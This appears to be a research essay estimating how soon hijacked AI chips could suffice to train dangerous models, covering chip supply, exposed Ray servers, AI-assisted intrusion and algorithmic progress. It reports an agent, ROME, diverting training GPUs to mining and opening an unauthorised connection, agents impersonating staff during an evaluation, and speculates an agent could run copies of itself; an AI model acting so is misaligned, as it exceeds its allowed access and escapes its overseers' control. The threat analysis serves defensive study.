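**(chips in service × share poorly protected × share of those a thief can take and hold × FLOP per chip) ÷ FLOP the model needs**

A thief has enough computing power once the amount they can hijack matches the amount they need. Chip makers add to the supply of chips that could be hijacked every quarter, and better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given level of ability. Researchers have measured both trends, but they know much less about how many chips are poorly secured or how much AI is making break-ins faster and cheaper.

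### More chips, and faster ones

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI compute at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, counting chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later put the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Around 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six.

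The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If the number of chips running also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will rise from 16 million at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

If a thief kept the same share of this stock, their stolen compute would grow at the same rate. The largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster had at most 47 H100-equivalents in November 2025. Two years of growth at this rate would raise that figure to about 290, just enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

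Part of the growth comes from faster chips rather than more of them. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled. Each chip had about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s. Thieves therefore get more from each new server they break into, even though the number of servers grows more slowly than total computing power.

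Newer hardware is also better suited to running AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. This favours running models on hijacked machines, which is more realistic than training them there.

Some hijacked hardware adds nothing to the total compute that could be stolen for AI training. The Bitcoin-mining machines that attackers hijacked in November 2026, for example, contain chips designed for a single calculation, so they cannot train a model. Epoch AI compares decentralised training with the Bitcoin network, worth about $30 billion, to show how much equipment people might pay for. The comparison does not address whether anyone could reuse the miners' machines.

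### A few large owners

Most of the new chips go to companies with large security teams. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The amount of compute outside the five companies probably more than doubled in 2025, even though its share fell, because the total tripled. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year, 29%, or 5.8 million, were outside the five companies. Some of these belong to owners that are not easy targets, such as SpaceX's AI division.

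The leading AI developers may soon use a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five of them totaling about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole. If they started with 20% of the world's AI computing power and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have 40% in about two and a half years. Their chips are in constant use, which makes it harder to steal computing power from them unnoticed.

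The location of AI computing power also helps defenders. Since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States, so one government could set security standards for most of it.

But the owner of a chip often doesn't control who logs in to it. The five companies rent many of their chips to customers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz found that many of the exposed Ray servers were in cloud-hosted AI environments. A start-up can leave a server open to the internet even if its chips are in one of Amazon's guarded buildings.

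Large sites are also more valuable targets. Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the largest in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It estimates that an earlier record-holder, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. The 29,000 H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would be about 4% of that site, and the 2,900 needed for 10^25 FLOP would be 0.4%. An operator would surely investigate losing 4% of its chips for three months, but might at first attribute a 0.4% loss to faults and maintenance. Concentrating compute in large sites therefore makes successful thefts rarer but potentially much larger.

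### The poorly protected share

The best evidence on careless owners is the number of exposed Ray servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe a tenfold increase between the discovery of the first ShadowRay campaign in 2024 and November 2025, but the counts they give, from "a few thousand" to more than 230,000, amount to a much steeper rise. Even a tenfold increase is probably faster than the growth in the stock of chips, which would have grown roughly sixfold over the same period if it tripled each year.

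This doesn't show that a growing share of AI chips is badly protected, because Ray became more popular, many Ray servers have no AI chip, and publicity about the first campaign gave researchers a reason to set up decoys. There seems to be no published estimate of the share of the world's AI chips that sit in exposed servers, or of how that share has changed.

Attackers still have opportunities, though. Ray's developers regard the weakness behind both campaigns as a feature and have never removed it. In August 2026, attackers exploited a second flaw in Ray.

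Older hardware may become the least secure part of the stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI chips generally last several years, so many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still working. As the largest companies replace them, some may pass to smaller owners with less money for security. An A100 that a leading developer no longer wants would still give a hijacker a third of the computing power of an H100.

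### Automated intrusion and defence

Attackers already use AI to help them break into computers. Lumelsky and Elbaz think that a language model wrote much of the ShadowRay 2.0 code, because it contains explanatory notes and pointless messages of the kind that models tend to add. This is an inference from the code's style, but a reasonable one.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The company estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. In the AWS intrusion that Brucato and Clark studied the same month, the intruder gained full control of the account in eight minutes.

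Models have become more skilled since then. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model for such work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

So far, ordinary people don't seem to be suffering more attacks. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and a household survey would miss nearly all attacks on AI clusters.

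The thief may even be an AI system. *Let It Flow* (2025), in which the developers of Alibaba's ROME agent describe how they built it, reports that the agent diverted some of its own training machines' GPUs to mining cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The developers learned of the problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. They attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning rather than to anyone's instructions. ROME was already running on the machines and did not have to break in, so the case resembles theft by an employee more than a botnet. An agent that can divert chips to mining might also divert them to running copies of itself, though ROME is not reported to have done so.

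Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes three incidents in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during a safety evaluation by another company, Trajectory Labs. The agents did not reach any private data.

Defenders are automating too. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. The average cost was about $152 a task. Such systems could remove many of the flaws that attackers rely on, if owners install the repairs. They would not have protected the servers hijacked in the ShadowRay campaigns, whose owners had exposed software that was working as designed. A tool that checked a company's own servers for such mistakes would have helped more.

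Automation seems likely to widen the security gap between careful and careless owners. A large cloud company can have AI systems watch its network all day, whereas a laboratory that has forgotten about a server won't respond to an alert about it.

Cheaper break-ins also solve only part of a thief's problem. Suppose that a thief wants to keep the hypothetical fleet of 2,300 servers running for 100 days, and holds each server for a week on average. Replacing the lost ones would take

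2,300 × 100 ÷ 7 ≈ 33,000 break-ins,

which an automated attacker might well manage. But for the thief to have an even chance of avoiding exposure, fewer than one victim in about 47,000 would have to uncover the whole operation. If automated defences cut the average hold to a day, the thief would need 230,000 break-ins, as many as all the exposed Ray servers that Lumelsky and Elbaz counted. Faster attacks don't help much if owners also recover their machines faster.

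### How fast the need for compute is falling

Better algorithms help a thief without anyone having to break into another machine. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

**C = k × log(F) + b**

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models that Meta had trained by the same method at different sizes, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach the same score therefore fell each year by a factor of

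e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The factor is very uncertain. It ranged from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50, depending on which family of Meta's models was used.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, gives higher figures. It tracks the most efficient model to reach each level of ability, and finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. Sixty looks too high as a general rate, because some of the starting points, such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, probably used far more compute than they needed, which made them easy for later models to match with much less. The post's forecast for the following year was a factor of about 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

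A thief may not benefit from all of this progress. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low score on a general knowledge test fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly sevenfold a year. But improvements that spread across the whole field accounted for only a 7.5-fold reduction, or about threefold a year. Much of the rest came from companies' own techniques and data, including help from larger "teacher" models. A thief who has only published methods should expect a reduction closer to threefold a year.

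Earlier research had found that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations on small models, surveyed the others, and could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the remaining gain came from innovations that help more as compute increases, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If later innovations work the same way, they help large companies more than thieves. However, the largest models in the study had about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a thief would want, so the effect at 10^24 FLOP may be much weaker.

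It is also uncertain how much frontier progress comes from algorithms. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of leading models' performance to compute, while Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years. Inflated compute estimates may explain part of the disagreement. Kaplan thinks outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind Claude models, and any study that relies on such estimates would overstate compute's contribution.

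Any fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies also set limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures. Such a limit wouldn't need updating as algorithms improve, because it is based on the model's performance rather than the compute used to train it. But someone has to test the model and report the score, and a person training a model on hijacked computers wouldn't do either.

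### The 725-chip fleet in two years

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, about what Nesov thinks a developer with the newest methods would need to reproduce Claude Fable 5.0. If the need falls sixfold a year, then in two years it will be

10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The hypothetical fleet of 725 H100-equivalents could supply that in 112 days. This result depends on several assumptions:

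- The sixfold rate continues for two years and applies to this capability.
- The thief knows the improved methods and has suitable training data.
- The fleet exists, and the thief keeps all of it for 112 days.
- The chips achieve 40% utilisation.
- Nothing is lost by scattering the work across many machines.

The last assumption is certainly false for a fleet of 2,300 servers. At the 15% to 42% efficiency that Rahman's simulations gave for networks of more than 30 nodes, the run would take between nine months and two years. The rate of algorithmic progress matters even more:

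| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | FLOP needed in two years | Time on 725 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest estimate in Ho and colleagues | 10^26 | 11 years |
| 3-fold | Progress shared by the whole field, from Mertens and colleagues | 1.1 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 6-fold | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 | 112 days |
| 16-fold | Lower MIRI figure | 3.9 × 10^23 | 16 days |
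| 60-fold | Higher MIRI figure | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1 day |

The largest hijacked cluster in ShadowRay 2.0 could perform at most about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, roughly 1/600 of the compute needed for this capability. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year and the hijacked cluster grew 2.5-fold a year, the gap would shrink 15-fold a year and close in a little under two and a half years. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, the gap would close in a little over three years.

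### The frontier moves too

By then, the capability would no longer be new. Leading developers have increased their training compute about fivefold a year. At that rate, if a leading model is trained with 10^26 FLOP today, its successor in two years would be trained with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 900 times as much as the thief's run, and with algorithms at least as good. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve each year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5, so the thief would be two such improvements behind. The gap may be wider, since Epoch AI finds that the best capability scores have risen almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before.

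How reassuring this is depends on the danger. In hacking, defenders with much better models could find and fix the flaws that an older model could exploit. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would remain dangerous however good newer models were.

In either case, the thief would probably not need to train it. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind in cyber skill, anyone could download a model with today's best hacking abilities by mid-2027, about a year and a half before the fleet could begin its training run. As the compute needed to reproduce an old capability falls, training it on stolen chips gets easier, but it also becomes more likely that someone has already released an open-weight model that has it.

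Running models is getting cheaper as well. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Renting 2,300 A100s to run 10,000 agents for a week costs at least $1.2 million today. Even at the slowest rate, running the same number of equally capable agents for a week would cost about $130,000 a year from now. More criminals could then afford to rent, and hijacking would save them less.

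If governments halted frontier development under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, developers would stop releasing stronger open-weight models, so a thief could no longer wait to download one. Rahman assumes that such a treaty would also slow algorithmic progress to a factor of about 1.65 a year. After two years, the capability would still need 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take the 725 H100-equivalents about four years to perform. A pause that stopped large training runs but not research on algorithms would be much more favourable to a thief, who would get the full benefit of better methods while having no comparable model to download.
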